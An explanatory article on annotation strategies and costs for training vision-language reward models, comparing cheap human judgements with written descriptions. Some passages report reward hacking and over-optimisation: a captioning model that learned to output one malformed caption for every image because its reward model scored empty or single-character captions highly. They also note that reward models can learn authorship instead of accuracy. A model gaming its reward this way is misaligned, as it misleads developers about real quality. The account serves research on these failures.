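# Cheap human evaluation versus full supervision in training reward models for vision-language outputs

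## What do annotators do, and what does a reward model learn from it?

A reward model is a neural network that scores the outputs of another model, called the policy. Developers use one when people can recognise a good output, such as a good description of a photograph, but no formula can compute how good it is. People judge a sample of outputs, and the reward model learns to predict their judgements. It then scores far more outputs than people have time to read, and developers train the policy to score higher.

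The policy is a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and answers in text. GPT-5 and Gemini are commercial examples, and LLaVA is an open one used in many experiments. In a typical design, an image encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers, a small connecting layer converts these into a form that a language model accepts, and the language model writes the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Each token depends on the image, the prompt and the tokens already written.

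Annotators can provide training data for a reward model cheaply, by judging the policy's answers, or expensively, by writing the correct answers themselves. Yan, Bai and colleagues (2024) argued in *ViGoR* for "much cheaper human evaluations instead of full supervisions".

### Why long descriptions mix true and false sentences

A hallucination is a statement in the output that the image does not support. Chen, Min and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection*, sort hallucinations by whether the error concerns an object (apples described as peaches), an attribute such as colour or shape, or the scene, such as which object is to the left of another. The likely causes they list include noisy training data, a poor match between how the model handles images and how it handles text, and strong language priors, which are expectations about wording that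 come from text alone.

Most sentences in image descriptions written by recent models are true. For *HalDec-Bench*, Saito, Shinoda and colleagues (2026) had people check descriptions from ten vision-language models sentence by sentence. Of the 93,180 sentences with a clear verdict, 15% were false. The rate was 26.6% for ShareGPT's captioner, an open model from 2023, and 6.5% for GPT-5. GPT-5's descriptions averaged 4.5 sentences, so if errors fell independently, about a quarter of its descriptions would contain at least one false sentence. For the 2023 model, whose descriptions averaged 8.8 sentences, the share would be more than nine in ten. Errors probably cluster on hard images, which would lower both figures. For *DetailVerifyBench*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) chose images they expected to cause errors, and found at least one error in 26% of Gemini-3-Pro's captions for nature photographs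 and 90% of its captions for film posters.

It is less clear where in a description the false sentences fall. *From Token Correction to Claim Admission* (2026) reports that in captions by LLaVA-1.5, now an old model, 4.12% of object mentions were false in the first claim and 17.92% from the fourth claim on. Length may not be the cause. In *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025) cropped images to about a third of their area, or put two sentences of description into the prompt, and in both cases three early open models began to hallucinate sooner. Their explanation is that a model with few recognisable things left to describe starts guessing in order to make the text complete and coherent. Early errors also seem to lead to later ones. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* (2025) reports that removing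 a false object from the second sentence made false objects less likely in later sentences. In the newer descriptions that Saito and colleagues collected, the error rate was again lowest in the first sentence, but it peaked in the second to fourth sentences and fell after the sixth, where a description often closes with a general remark.

### From preference pairs to a score

To make a reward model, developers usually take a trained language model and replace its last layer, which predicts the next token, with one that outputs a single number, as Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) explain in *MM-RLHF*. The usual training data are preference pairs: two outputs for the same image and prompt, with a mark on the better one. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, carried this method over from text to conversations about images. For each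 pair the loss, which training tries to make small, is

loss = −log σ(r(better) − r(worse))

where r is the reward model's score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The formula rests on the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons from 1952. As Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) set out in *RewardBench 2*, it takes the probability that output A beats output B to be e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)), which equals σ(r(A) − r(B)). A small loss therefore means that the reward model gives high probability to the choices people actually made.

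Suppose the better caption scores 1.2 and the worse one 0.4. The difference is 0.8, σ(0.8) is about 0.69, and the loss is about 0.37. If the two scores are swapped, the difference is −0.8, σ(−0.8) is about 0.31, and the loss rises to about 1.17. Training changes the network's weights to raise the better caption's score relative to the worse one's, and the push is stronger when the pair is in the wrong order.

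The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 to both changes nothing, and the amount added can even vary from prompt to prompt. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* that a score of 0.8 therefore has no stable meaning across prompts. The formula also doesn't include the annotator's reason for preferring a caption. Any feature that separates better from worse captions in the training pairs will lower the loss, whether it is accuracy, length or phrasing.

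Developers use the reward model in reinforcement learning, where the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes high-scoring answers more likely. Sun and colleagues maximise r − β·KL, where r is the reward model's score, KL (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far the policy's probabilities have drifted from those of the starting model, and β sets how strongly that drift is penalised. They penalise drift because a reward model is reliable only on outputs similar to those it was trained on. On other outputs, the score can keep rising while true quality stalls or falls, which is called over-optimisation.

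In best-of-n selection, also known as rejection sampling, the policy generates n outputs for one prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. This leaves the policy unchanged. The unstable zero point doesn't affect the choice, since all the candidates answer the same prompt. But if every candidate gets the same detail wrong, no reward model can select a correct one. Developers can also train the policy on the selected outputs, as Yan and colleagues did with the best of five.

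Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on the preference pairs without a separate reward model. Its loss has the same form as the reward model's, but replaces r with β times the logarithm of a ratio, which is the probability that the policy gives an output divided by the probability that the starting model gives it. The policy learns to raise the probability of the better output relative to the worse one. Annotators do the same work as they would for a reward model and make the same mistakes. Malik and colleagues compared DPO with PPO, which uses a reward model, on nine text-only tasks. Their starting model averaged 54.1, DPO raised the average to 60.3, and the best PPO run on the same preference data scored higher. For image captions, Li and colleagues ran one round of DPO on carefully chosen pairs of a policy's own outputs, and the share of captions naming an absent object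 fell from 44.6% to 39.0%. Randomly picked pairs brought it to 41.2%, so choosing pairs carefully added rather little.

### Five ways to annotate one caption

A vision-language model might write this caption for a photograph: "A woman in a green coat is waiting at a tram stop. She has a folded newspaper under her arm. A brown dog on a red leash sits beside her. A number 9 tram is approaching." The leash in the photograph is blue, so the third sentence is false. The caption also leaves out a boy on a bicycle. A rival caption for the same photograph reads: "A woman and her dog are standing at a tram stop."

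| Act, from least to most effort | What the annotator hands over |
| --- | --- |
| Choosing between two captions | "The rival is better" |
| Scoring one caption | "3 out of 5" |
| Marking each sentence | True, true, false, true |
| Correcting the false sentence | "Red" becomes "blue" |
| Writing a full description | A new text with the blue leash and the boy |

The first four acts start from something that the model has written. The last is full supervision.

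A choice between two responses gives the reward model one bit of information. Sun and colleagues told their crowd workers to prefer the response with fewer hallucinations, and to consider helpfulness only when neither response had any. Under that rule, workers should choose the shorter response, although it omits the newspaper and the tram. The hallucinated leash in the longer response would explain that choice, but so would the shorter response's length or the fact that it doesn't mention the tram, and only many other pairs can rule those explanations out.

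Annotators can score a caption without comparing it with another, and the score can distinguish a caption with one error from a caption with four. But a 3 could reflect the leash or the missing boy, and another annotator might give the same caption a 4. To use scores in the preference loss, developers have to compare two captions of the same image, which again discards the absolute level. Zhang and colleagues captured some of the reasons for annotators' judgements by asking for separate scores on helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethics, along with a ranking and a written justification. A choice and an overall score are both holistic labels, meaning that each is a single judgement of the whole output.

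Annotators can give fine-grained labels by marking each sentence. The reward model then has evidence that the error is in the third sentence and that the other three deserve credit. The labels still don't show whether the dog, its colour or the leash is wrong unless the annotator adds the type of error. They also don't record that the boy was left out, because an omission has no sentence to mark, so annotators need a separate question about what is missing. Saito and colleagues allowed a third verdict, "unknown", for objects too small to make out and for claims about smells or wind, which keeps guesses out of the data. They centred their benchmark on sentences partly because people disagree more about which exact words are wrong.

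A correction shows both where the error is and what the right fact is. Wang and colleagues asked annotators to change only what was wrong, so that an automatic comparison of the two texts identified the faulty words. The two versions also form a preference pair with the same length, style and author. Only the difference between "red" and "blue" can therefore explain the preference, and the reward model still learns nothing about the boy.

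Only the full description mentions him and shows what a complete answer contains. But it doesn't point to the leash. The new text differs from the model's caption in nearly every word, so a reward model trained on the two as a pair can reduce its loss by learning to recognise who wrote which. Li and colleagues trained a reward model on similar pairs, with human captions labelled as better and the policy's captions as worse. It scored 36% on a benchmark of pairs, where guessing gives about 50%, and in every best-of-n test it picked the caption with more hallucinations. This was one experiment with a very small scoring layer on top of a frozen network, so it doesn't show that written descriptions are useless for reward models. It does suggest that the label that takes the most work isn't necessarily the most informative, and that a written description may be more useful as text for the policy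 to imitate.

### What "cheap" refers to

The cost of annotation depends on both what the annotator does and who the annotator is. Judging an output is usually cheaper than writing one. Crowd workers, who are hired for short tasks with little training, cost less than trained annotators, who have practised the task and passed a test in it. Experts with professional knowledge of the subject usually cost the most. Any of these annotators can do either kind of task. For example, a radiologist can choose between two reports on an X-ray, and a crowd worker can write a full description of a street scene.

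Published datasets differ in both who the annotators are and what they do, which makes the datasets hard to compare. Yan and colleagues had crowd workers mark sentences. Saito and colleagues tested five annotators on a hundred images, kept those who met their standard and audited the work in batches, so their labels come from trained annotators. Zhang and colleagues employed more than 50 annotators, with eight researchers to support and check them. When all the answers to a question were poor, the annotators wrote a correct one, so the dataset contains some full supervision even though it counts as human evaluation. If a reward model built on it beats one built on crowd workers' choices, the gain could come from the annotators, the task they were given or the checking of their work.

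### How to tell whether a reward model is good

The simplest way to evaluate a reward model is to measure its agreement with held-out human labels, which developers set aside before training. The usual measure is accuracy, which *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) defines as the proportion of output pairs that the reward model ranks correctly. But the held-out labels come from the same annotators as the training labels, so if those annotators all favour long captions, a reward model that has learned the same preference will look accurate.

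Reward benchmarks measure the same accuracy on a fixed public set of pairs, so that reward models from different groups can be compared. For one of them, VL-RewardBench, *Learning What Matters* (2026) lists overall accuracies of 73.0% for Skywork-VL-Reward, 65.8% for GPT-4o as a judge, and 50.2%, about chance, for the reward model of Zhang and colleagues.

The most direct test of a reward model is the quality of the policy that developers train or select with it, and benchmark accuracy does not reliably predict that quality. For plain text, Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between benchmark score and best-of-16 results across 113 reward models. The link was weak when they used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning. Models with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies, and some high scorers did badly because they were built from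 a different base model than the policy. For text about images, the evidence is thinner and less encouraging. Li and colleagues found that benchmark accuracy did not predict gains from best-of-n selection in either direction. Their best caption selector reduced the share of captions that mentioned an absent object by 5.1 points, yet it scored 61.5% on VL-RewardBench, while two reward models that gave no such improvement scored 66.9% and 68.2%.

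Policy quality needs its own measure, though, and that measure can be narrow. Li and colleagues used the same automatic check for absent objects to label the training pairs and to grade the result. The check covers only a fixed list of object types, so it would miss a color error, such as a blue leash described as red.

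## What does each kind of annotation cost?

The cost of a label depends on how long it takes and what the annotator earns per hour. Developers also pay for work that yields no usable label, such as annotator training, checking and discarded judgements. Few research groups publish all of these numbers, so some figures in this section are calculated from totals and headcounts. Several others come from text-only projects because the work on images has no equivalent figures.

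### Choosing between two answers

Sun and colleagues bought 10,000 preferences between responses about images for $3,000, or $0.30 each. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, paid $16.50 an hour for judgements of text-only answers to factual questions. At that rate, $0.30 buys 65 seconds of work. In that time, a worker would have to look at the image, read the conversation and both responses, and decide which response had more hallucinations. That is probably enough time for short answers, but it seems tight for two detailed descriptions. Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues (2026), in *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, paid German-speaking crowd workers less, £9 an hour (roughly $12), to label restaurant reviews. At that rate, $0.30 buys about 90 seconds.

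Wu and colleagues also collected preferences, at almost the same price per pair as for images. Workers compared every pair among four answers to each question, for a total of six comparisons. This took about 6 minutes and cost $1.65 per question, or about 1 minute and $0.28 per pair. But six pairs from four answers provide less information than six unrelated pairs, because a worker who prefers A to B and B to C will usually prefer A to C. There are 24 ways to rank four answers without ties, so a ranking holds at most log₂ 24 ≈ 4.6 bits, while six unrelated choices could hold 6.

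For another text-only dataset, *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that each pair took 10 seconds to 5 minutes to label, at an estimated cost of $0.10 to $0.70. The fast labels were partly machine work, since annotators could use search engines and language models, and a language model often checked the responses beforehand when a question had an objective answer. The team also prioritized clear-cut pairs and discarded those that annotators couldn't decide. A sample budget in the paper uses $0.50 per human label, but that price is an assumption.

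Xiao, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision Language Models*, put the cost of 16,000 human preference labels at $4,800 and the time at 20 seconds or more per label. Their own machine-made labels cost $600, or 12.5% of the human price. The paper gives no basis for the human price, which works out at exactly $0.30 per label, so it may be the rate that Sun and colleagues paid, multiplied by 16,000.

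The time and the price are also hard to reconcile, since $0.30 for 20 seconds of work would be $54 an hour. At $16.50 an hour, 20 seconds of human work costs about $0.09, slightly less than the $0.10 that Xiao and colleagues give for a label from GPT-4V, an early vision-language model from OpenAI. Their own labels would then cost 41% of the human price. Human labeling may take well over 20 seconds, in which case the saving is larger.

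### Marking and correcting one answer

The available figure for judging image descriptions sentence by sentence is an upper limit of about 7 minutes per caption. Yan and colleagues had 15 annotators label 15,440 captions in about three weeks, which comes to 1,800 hours if all of them worked 40 hours a week. For each false sentence, the annotators picked the type of error from a list. They also judged whether each sentence offered a thoughtful interpretation of the image, rated the description's level of detail, and identified what was missing from it. At $16.50 an hour, 7 minutes would cost $1.93. The actual pay is hard to guess because Yan and colleagues call the annotators crowd workers in one passage and professional annotators in another.

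Zhang and colleagues report an average of over 8 minutes for each image question with long answers. In that time, annotators scored and ranked answers from several models and justified their judgments. The whole dataset has about 120,000 answer pairs from 30,000 questions, or about four pairs per question. If the questions with long answers also averaged four pairs, each pair took about 2 minutes.

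The same project shows that an upper limit on annotation time calculated from headcount can be far above the actual time. Fifty annotators working full time for two months could have spent about 35 minutes on every question, not counting the time of the eight experts who supported them. But only a third of the questions were long image questions, and the short ones can hardly have taken half an hour each. Many of the annotators probably worked part time, and they must have spent some of their hours redoing poor labels. By the same reasoning, the captions that Yan and colleagues collected may have taken well under 7 minutes each.

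Wu and colleagues provide the cleanest comparison of two kinds of label, because the same workers did both tasks at the same rate of pay. Marking every error in one answer took about 6 minutes and cost $1.65, the same as comparing four answers. The marking task also asked workers to rewrite the answer to fix those errors, so the developer got a correction as well as a fine-grained label. Fine-grained labels therefore cost the same as preferences per question but four times as much per answer, because workers judged one answer to each question instead of four.

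### Writing the answer from scratch

Yan and colleagues assume, without measuring it, that high-quality human annotation for direct training is too expensive for many uses. The nearest measurement is again for text only. Wu and colleagues cite an earlier project in which each human-written answer took about 15 minutes. At the rate Wu and colleagues paid, each such answer would cost $4.13, which is 2.5 times as much as marking and correcting one answer and 15 times as much as choosing between two answers once.

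A full image description could take more or less time than the 15 minutes spent on each of these written answers. The answers averaged only about 65 words, but the questions were ambiguous, so writers probably spent much of the time working out what a full answer had to cover. A person describing a photograph has the facts in view and may write faster, but a complete description of a busy scene may need far more than 65 words.

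In the table, "reported" marks a number that the researchers give, and "arithmetic" marks one calculated from their totals. A dash means neither is available.

| Source | One item | Time | Money |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Text about images** | | | |
| Sun and colleagues | Choice between two responses | – | $0.30 (arithmetic) |
| Xiao and colleagues | Human preference label, basis unclear | 20 seconds or more (reported) | $0.30 (arithmetic) |
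| Yan and colleagues | One caption, marked by sentence | At most about 7 minutes (arithmetic) | – |
| Zhang and colleagues | One question, several long answers scored and ranked | Over 8 minutes (reported) | – |
| **Text only** | | | |
| Liu and colleagues | Choice between two answers, with software help | 10 seconds to 5 minutes (reported) | $0.10 to $0.70 (reported) |
| Wu and colleagues | Choice between two answers, one of six per question | 1 minute (arithmetic) | $0.28 (arithmetic) |
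| Wu and colleagues | One answer, errors marked and corrected | 6 minutes (reported) | $1.65 (reported) |
| Wu and colleagues, citing an earlier project | One answer written by a person | 15 minutes (reported) | $4.13 (arithmetic, at $16.50 an hour) |

### When the annotator is an expert

An annotator's hourly pay can matter more than the task. If judging an answer takes 6 minutes and writing one takes 15, as in the text-only figures, judging is cheaper only when the judge earns less than 2.5 times the writer's hourly pay. For a crowd worker paid $16.50 an hour to write, that limit is $41.25 an hour. At a hypothetical $100 an hour, an expert's 6-minute judgement would cost $10, more than twice as much as the crowd worker's written answer. But a crowd worker can't write a correct report on an X-ray, so for specialist images the relevant comparison is between an expert who judges and an expert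 who writes. At equal hourly pay, writing would cost 2.5 times as much as judging, if the times carry over.

Research datasets are a poor guide to what experts charge, because the experts are often students or members of the research team. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, one author labelled pairs at the start of the project and others joined later, all without pay. Three doctoral students in computer science did all the annotation for *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), which includes a benchmark for reward models. A company repeating either project would have to hire annotators, and the published costs don't show what it would pay them.

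### Work that produces no usable label

Someone has to write instructions before labeling can begin. Yan and colleagues gave annotators detailed guidelines with many worked examples. Donhauser and colleagues had two experienced annotators label 924 sentences for a reference set, in five batches. After each batch, the two discussed their disagreements and refined the rules. They then changed 48 of the sentences to match the final version.

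In the same study, two of the student annotators misread the task despite written guidelines and a video. They marked categories that a review didn't mention as neutral instead of leaving them blank. A majority vote among three annotators removes such a mistake only if just one of them makes it. Developers can catch it earlier with an entry test, such as the hundred-image trial Saito and colleagues used, but the test also costs money, including pay for the people who fail it.

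Developers also pay for annotations they later discard. For their benchmark, Jin and colleagues asked annotators to write a criterion for each comparison, and three people then chose the better response under that criterion. The team dropped 23% of the items because the criterion was invalid and then 15% because the three choices conflicted. If the 15% refers to the items left after the first cut, about 65% survived, so each usable item cost about 1.5 times the raw price. With three choices per item and 15% of items lost, each surviving item required 3/0.85 ≈ 3.5 choices, which would cost $1.06 at $0.30 per choice. The benchmark covers audio, video and 3D objects as well as images and text. Developers usually accept a lower standard for training data than for benchmarks, so their losses may be smaller.

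A developer can pay annotators to repair difficult items instead of discarding them. When all the answers to a question were equally good, Zhang and colleagues' annotators put deliberate errors into one to create a worse answer, and when all the answers were poor, they wrote a correct one. This preserves the work already done on the question, but it turns a quick judgement into a writing task. The 8-minute average doesn't show how often this happened.

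Developers sometimes reduce annotation time by choosing easier material. Yan and colleagues first tried ADE20K, a collection of complex scenes, but found that judging descriptions of them was very demanding for annotators. They switched to simpler photographs from the COCO dataset for the human labels, but still used the ADE20K images to train the policy. The figure of 7 minutes per caption therefore applies to the simpler images, while the reward model had to score descriptions of harder ones.

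### How long labels stay useful

An evaluation label concerns one output of one model. A caption that calls the blue leash in the tram photograph red will always be wrong, but the next model may not make that mistake, and may make others that the labels don't cover. Yan and colleagues name this as a limitation of their dataset, because its labels belong to one version of one model and a model that behaves differently may need new ones. The problem can arise within a single project, since the policy changes as it trains. Sun and colleagues note that earlier text-only projects handled this by repeatedly collecting new feedback, and they looked for an alternative partly because of the cost.

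A written description stays useful for longer than labels on a model's answers because it is about the image. When Sun and colleagues trained their model in 2023, they reused captions from Flickr30k, a 2014 dataset, and answers to questions about images from a 2017 dataset. On the text-only figures, one written answer costs $4.13, while marking the answers of three successive models costs $4.95, so writing is cheaper if the developer would otherwise pay for detailed labels on each of those models. Simple choices are still much cheaper, since it would take about 15 rounds of them to reach the cost of one written answer.

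That calculation is too pessimistic because it assumes that old labels become worthless. Liu and colleagues built their training data entirely from preference pairs that others had published, and had people check and correct a small part of them. Zhang and colleagues collected answers from several strong models instead of one, which should cover a wider range of mistakes, although all of those models are now from an older generation. It is still unclear how quickly labels about images become less useful.

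Errors also cost more to find in the output of better models. At the error rates Saito and colleagues found, an annotator has to read about 4 sentences to find a false one from the 2023 captioner and about 15 to find one from GPT-5. If each sentence takes the same time to check, finding an error from GPT-5 costs about four times as much. It may cost even more, since the remaining errors are probably harder to spot.

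### How far apart the cheapest and dearest acts are

On average, writing an answer takes about 15 times as long as choosing one and 2.5 times as long as marking one up. The extremes differ by a factor of 90, from 10 seconds for the easiest text-only choice to 15 minutes for a written answer, but that compares the quickest case in one project with the average in another. For text about images, the figures cover only the cheaper kinds of annotation. A choice costs $0.30 and a marked caption perhaps $2 at most, if the annotators earn $16.50 an hour, which is about six times as much.

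Most other comparisons between rows of the table are unreliable. The $0.30 that Sun and colleagues paid is listed without a time, and the 7 minutes per caption without a wage, so comparing them requires guessing both. The 8 minutes that Zhang and colleagues report isn't comparable to a price per pair, because one question yields several pairs. The 15 minutes for writing and the 6 minutes for marking come from different projects, with different workers and instructions, and neither project involved images. A fair test would have the same annotators choose, mark, correct and write for the same set of images, and count the labels that survive checking.

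## Can judging a model's descriptions replace writing correct ones?

Marking up a description takes less time than writing one, but it only saves money if a policy trained on the marks ends up about as good as one trained on written descriptions. The argument that such a policy can be as good predates today's vision-language models. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed training AI systems of all kinds on human judgements, assuming that for many tasks "evaluation of outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior".

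### Why judging should be easier than writing

Leike and colleagues use "easier" to mean that judging takes less labour or fewer insights. They draw an analogy from the theory of computation, where finding a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once can take exponential time with known methods, but checking a proposed trip is quick. Describing a photograph is similar in some ways. A writer has to decide what is worth mentioning and put it into words, while a judge only has to compare each sentence with the picture.

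Cheap judgements aren't enough on their own, though. The reward model also has to learn from them well enough to score outputs that nobody has looked at, which Leike and colleagues treat as a separate assumption. And the policy has to produce a good output at least occasionally, because a judge can only choose among the outputs that exist. If all of this holds, people can train a model to do things they couldn't do themselves, whereas a model that imitates written answers is unlikely to become much better than the people who wrote them.

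Leike and colleagues make an exception for tasks with very few possible outcomes, such as yes-or-no questions. Judging a single fact about a photograph is close to such a task. To check whether the leash in the tram photograph is red, an annotator has to look at it, and so sees that it is blue. Judging that fact takes almost as much work as stating it. Judging saves work by sparing the annotator the rest of the writer's job, so it should save a lot on a long description and little on a one-word answer.

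### What a judge can't supply

Rejecting a false statement doesn't supply the true one. If an annotator marks "red leash" as false when the leash is blue, the policy can learn "blue" from later training only if it sometimes writes "blue" itself. If each output independently gets a detail right with probability p, at least one of five outputs gets it right with probability 1 − (1 − p)^5, which is 83% for p = 0.3 but only about 10% for p = 0.02. Selecting among outputs therefore works for details that the policy gets right fairly often, while written descriptions have their biggest advantage on details it almost never gets right.

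Whole descriptions are harder because every sentence has to be true. At the error rate that Saito and colleagues found for the 2023 captioner, only about 7% of descriptions would be entirely true if errors were independent. A set of five would include an entirely true one about 29% of the time. The rest of the time, even the best of the five would contain a false sentence. Five descriptions of the same difficult image probably share many mistakes, which makes it less likely that any of them is entirely true.

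Omissions take more work to judge than errors. A judge can check accuracy by going through the description sentence by sentence, but checking completeness means going through the photograph and asking whether the description mentions each important thing in it, which is much of what a writer would do. In the notation that Leike and colleagues borrow from logic, an accurate description has the form ∃x φ(x), meaning that there is a description x that passes a direct check. A complete one has the form ∃x ∀y φ(x, y), meaning that there is a description x that passes the check for every important thing y in the image. For problems of the second form, they propose that another AI system assist the judge. With captions, it could suggest things that might be missing.

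They also warn that if the evaluation leaves out one aspect of a task, training may change that aspect in arbitrary ways. For example, if annotators mark only errors, training doesn't penalize a policy for becoming vague.

People do notice some omissions. In *Teaching Machines to Describe Images via Natural Language Feedback* (2017), one crowd worker wanted a caption about a man holding a hot dog in a restaurant to mention his red sweater. Another pointed out that a living room had a couch and no bed. But these captions were only a few words long, and an omission is probably harder to spot in a paragraph that already mentions twenty things.

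### An early test with caption ratings

Sharma, Levinboim and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcing an Image Caption Generator Using Off-Line Human Feedback*, trained a captioning model on people's ratings of captions, and believed they were the first to do so. Their model had already learned from about 3.3 million web images and their attached text. The ratings covered about 130,000 captions written by other models. For each caption, ten people answered yes or no to whether it was good, and the average of their answers became its rating. That makes about 1.3 million answers, which can be a lot of work even when each one is very quick.

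Sharma and colleagues describe ratings as significantly cheaper than written captions, but give no prices. They also prefer ratings because developers who already pay people to evaluate their models get ratings at no extra cost, and because averaging ten ratings reduces noise, while there is no obvious way to average ten written captions.

The simplest method Sharma and colleagues tried was to add well-rated captions to the training text as if people had written them. This made no clear difference. New raters called 66.2% of the original model's captions good, compared with 66.7% after adding about 72,000 captions and 65.8% after adding only the 51,000 best-rated ones. Their explanation is that models trained on the same data had generated those captions, so the captioning model already assigned them high probability.

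They also trained a reward model to predict the ratings and used it for reinforcement learning. Its predictions had a rank correlation of about 0.52 with the real ratings, and the captioning model didn't improve (66.0%). When they gave the reward a very large weight, the captioning model produced the same malformed caption for every image. The reward model gave malformed captions, such as an empty string or a single full stop, more than 0.9 out of 1. Its training data contained no captions of this kind.

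The method that worked used the ratings directly, without a reward model. It raised the probability of captions with above-average ratings and lowered the probability of the rest. The share of good captions rose to 68.4%, and in side-by-side comparisons raters also found the new captions more informative and more correct than the original model's. Sharma and colleagues attribute the gain to the badly rated captions, which, unlike written captions, show the model mistakes it is likely to make.

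So the ratings were useful, but the gain was only about two points, and the reward model, which is supposed to extend the judgements to new outputs, failed. The experiment also didn't test spending the same money on new human-written captions. It shows that ratings can add to written text, but not whether they can replace it.

### How ViGoR turns marked sentences into training text

In 2024, Yan and colleagues could build their reward model from a vision-language model, which was a much better starting point. Their system, ViGoR, aims to improve visual grounding, the agreement between a text and the image it describes. They first fine-tuned the policy, LLaVA with 7 billion parameters, using an automatic score. Annotators then marked 15,440 captions that this improved version wrote for simple COCO photographs.

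The reward model was a copy of the improved LLaVA, trained on the sentence labels for five epochs (passes through the data). It writes its assessment as text instead of outputting a single number. The prompt contains the image, the description up to a certain sentence, and a request to assess only that last sentence. The earlier sentences are included because a sentence like "She has a folded newspaper under her arm" is unclear unless an earlier one mentions the woman. The reward model responds positively if it finds no error, and otherwise gives the type of error.

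The automatic score needs no annotators. Software extracts the nouns from a description, and Grounding DINO, an object detector that takes text prompts, searches the image for the object each noun names. The score goes up for each object found and down for each one not found. The detector can't reliably check colours or relationships between objects.

Yan and colleagues next used the more complex ADE20K scenes. The original LLaVA wrote five descriptions for each of 25,574 images, about 128,000 in total, or eight times as many as people had marked. The team took penalties from both scores, scaled them by their variance, and added them together. For each image, they kept the description with the smallest total penalty, using positive scores only to break ties. They then deleted any sentence that mentioned an object judged to be absent and fine-tuned LLaVA on the remaining text as if it were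 a correct human description. This took seven hours on eight processors.

LLaVA wrote every sentence in that text, so it can't include a fact that all five descriptions left out or got wrong. Deleting sentences helps when all five descriptions contain errors, but it can also remove true statements. If a description said "A cat and a brown dog sit beside her" and there was no cat, deleting the sentence would also remove the correct mention of the dog.

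The method also relies on a reward model trained on simple photographs to judge descriptions of complicated scenes. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) offers some support for this. It starts from the same premise that evaluation is easier than generation, and reports that evaluators trained on easier problems can stay effective on harder ones. This may not hold for crowded photographs, and the main results for ViGoR don't include a separate accuracy figure for the reward model on ADE20K.

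### What improved, and by how much

Yan and colleagues used GPT-4V to rank descriptions from four versions of LLaVA on 300 COCO images, from 1 (best) to 4 (worst).

| Version | Average over seven criteria | Hallucinations | Level of detail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original LLaVA | 3.24 | 3.28 | 3.01 |
| Human-trained reward only | 2.55 | 2.48 | 2.96 |
| Automatic score only | 2.24 | 2.26 | 2.06 |
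| Both | 1.97 | 1.97 | 1.97 |

The automatic score alone did better than the reward model trained on three weeks of human labelling. The human labels still added something, since the combination of the two ranked best. The experiment may understate the labels' value, because the reward model was trained on captions from the improved LLaVA but tested on captions from the original, which probably makes different mistakes.

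The detail column casts the most doubt on the idea that judging descriptions can replace writing them. The annotators had rated each description's level of detail and identified what was missing, yet the human-trained reward barely moved the rank for detail, from 3.01 to 2.96. The selection rule, which minimises penalties and mostly ignores merits, may partly explain this, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the automatic score used the same rule and improved detail a lot.

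These ranks only put the four versions in order, so they don't measure how many false sentences remain. The seven criteria also don't provide seven separate findings. The original LLaVA's average rank is 3.27 or 3.28 on six of them, so GPT-4V probably made one overall judgment and repeated it.

The full system also improved on benchmarks of short questions, although its training text consisted only of descriptions. Its score rose from 1.3 to 1.6 on MMHal-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers to 96 questions. The model that Sun and colleagues trained on crowd workers' choices scored 1.4. This is weak evidence that marked sentences are better than choices, because ViGoR also used the detector and a different training method. Its labels may also have cost up to ten times as much in total.

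The score on MME, which covers ten kinds of image content, rose from 960.1 to 1309.3. A quarter of that gain came from reading text in images, where the score rose from 57.5 to 145.0, although neither reward was designed to improve reading. The gains for colour (15.0 points) and position (31.6 points) were smaller, even though human labels should have made the most difference there, because annotators could mark colour and position errors that the detector mostly couldn't check.

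Results on a third benchmark, POPE, suggest a partial explanation. POPE consists of 3,000 yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in an image. The original LLaVA got between 50.8% and 54.4% right, depending on how the questions were chosen, and its average F1 score was 67.8. F1 combines precision, the share of "yes" answers that are correct, with recall, the share of present objects that the model confirms. LLaVA's precision was about 51%, so an F1 of 67.8 requires recall close to 100%, which means the model must have answered "yes" to nearly everything. After training, it got between 75.5% and 85.1% right, and F1 rose to 83.8.

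Learning to say "no" is an important improvement for a model that describes objects that aren't in the image. But it could also raise the model's scores on much of MME, which contains similar questions, without improving its ability to recognize what is in the image.

### What the ablation isolates

Yan and colleagues tested whether labeling each sentence of a description improves results over giving the whole description one holistic label. LLaVA scored 960.1 on the MME benchmark with no reward, 1027.4 with holistic labels and 1309.3 with sentence labels. The researchers made each holistic label from the sentence labels, calling a description bad if it had at least one false sentence.

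They present this as a test of human feedback, but 1309.3 is also the score of the full system, including the detector. If the human labels had reached that score on their own, the detector would have added nothing on MME, even though it helped a great deal in GPT-4V's rankings. The figure more likely belongs to the full system. It is unclear from the paper's main text whether the version with holistic labels also had the detector. If it didn't, the 282-point gap combines the benefits of sentence labels and the detector. If it did, the gap measures the benefit of sentence labels, but there is still no MME score for the human labels alone.

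The holistic labels were also a weak baseline. If nearly every description contains a false sentence, as estimated for the 2023 captioner, nearly all of them get the same label. A person who picks the better of two flawed descriptions provides more information than these labels do.

### Was human evaluation really cheaper?

The claim that evaluation is much cheaper than full supervision is plausible per item. That doesn't mean evaluation gives better value, and the comparisons in the paper's main text can't show whether it does, because none of them includes a LLaVA model trained on human-written descriptions.

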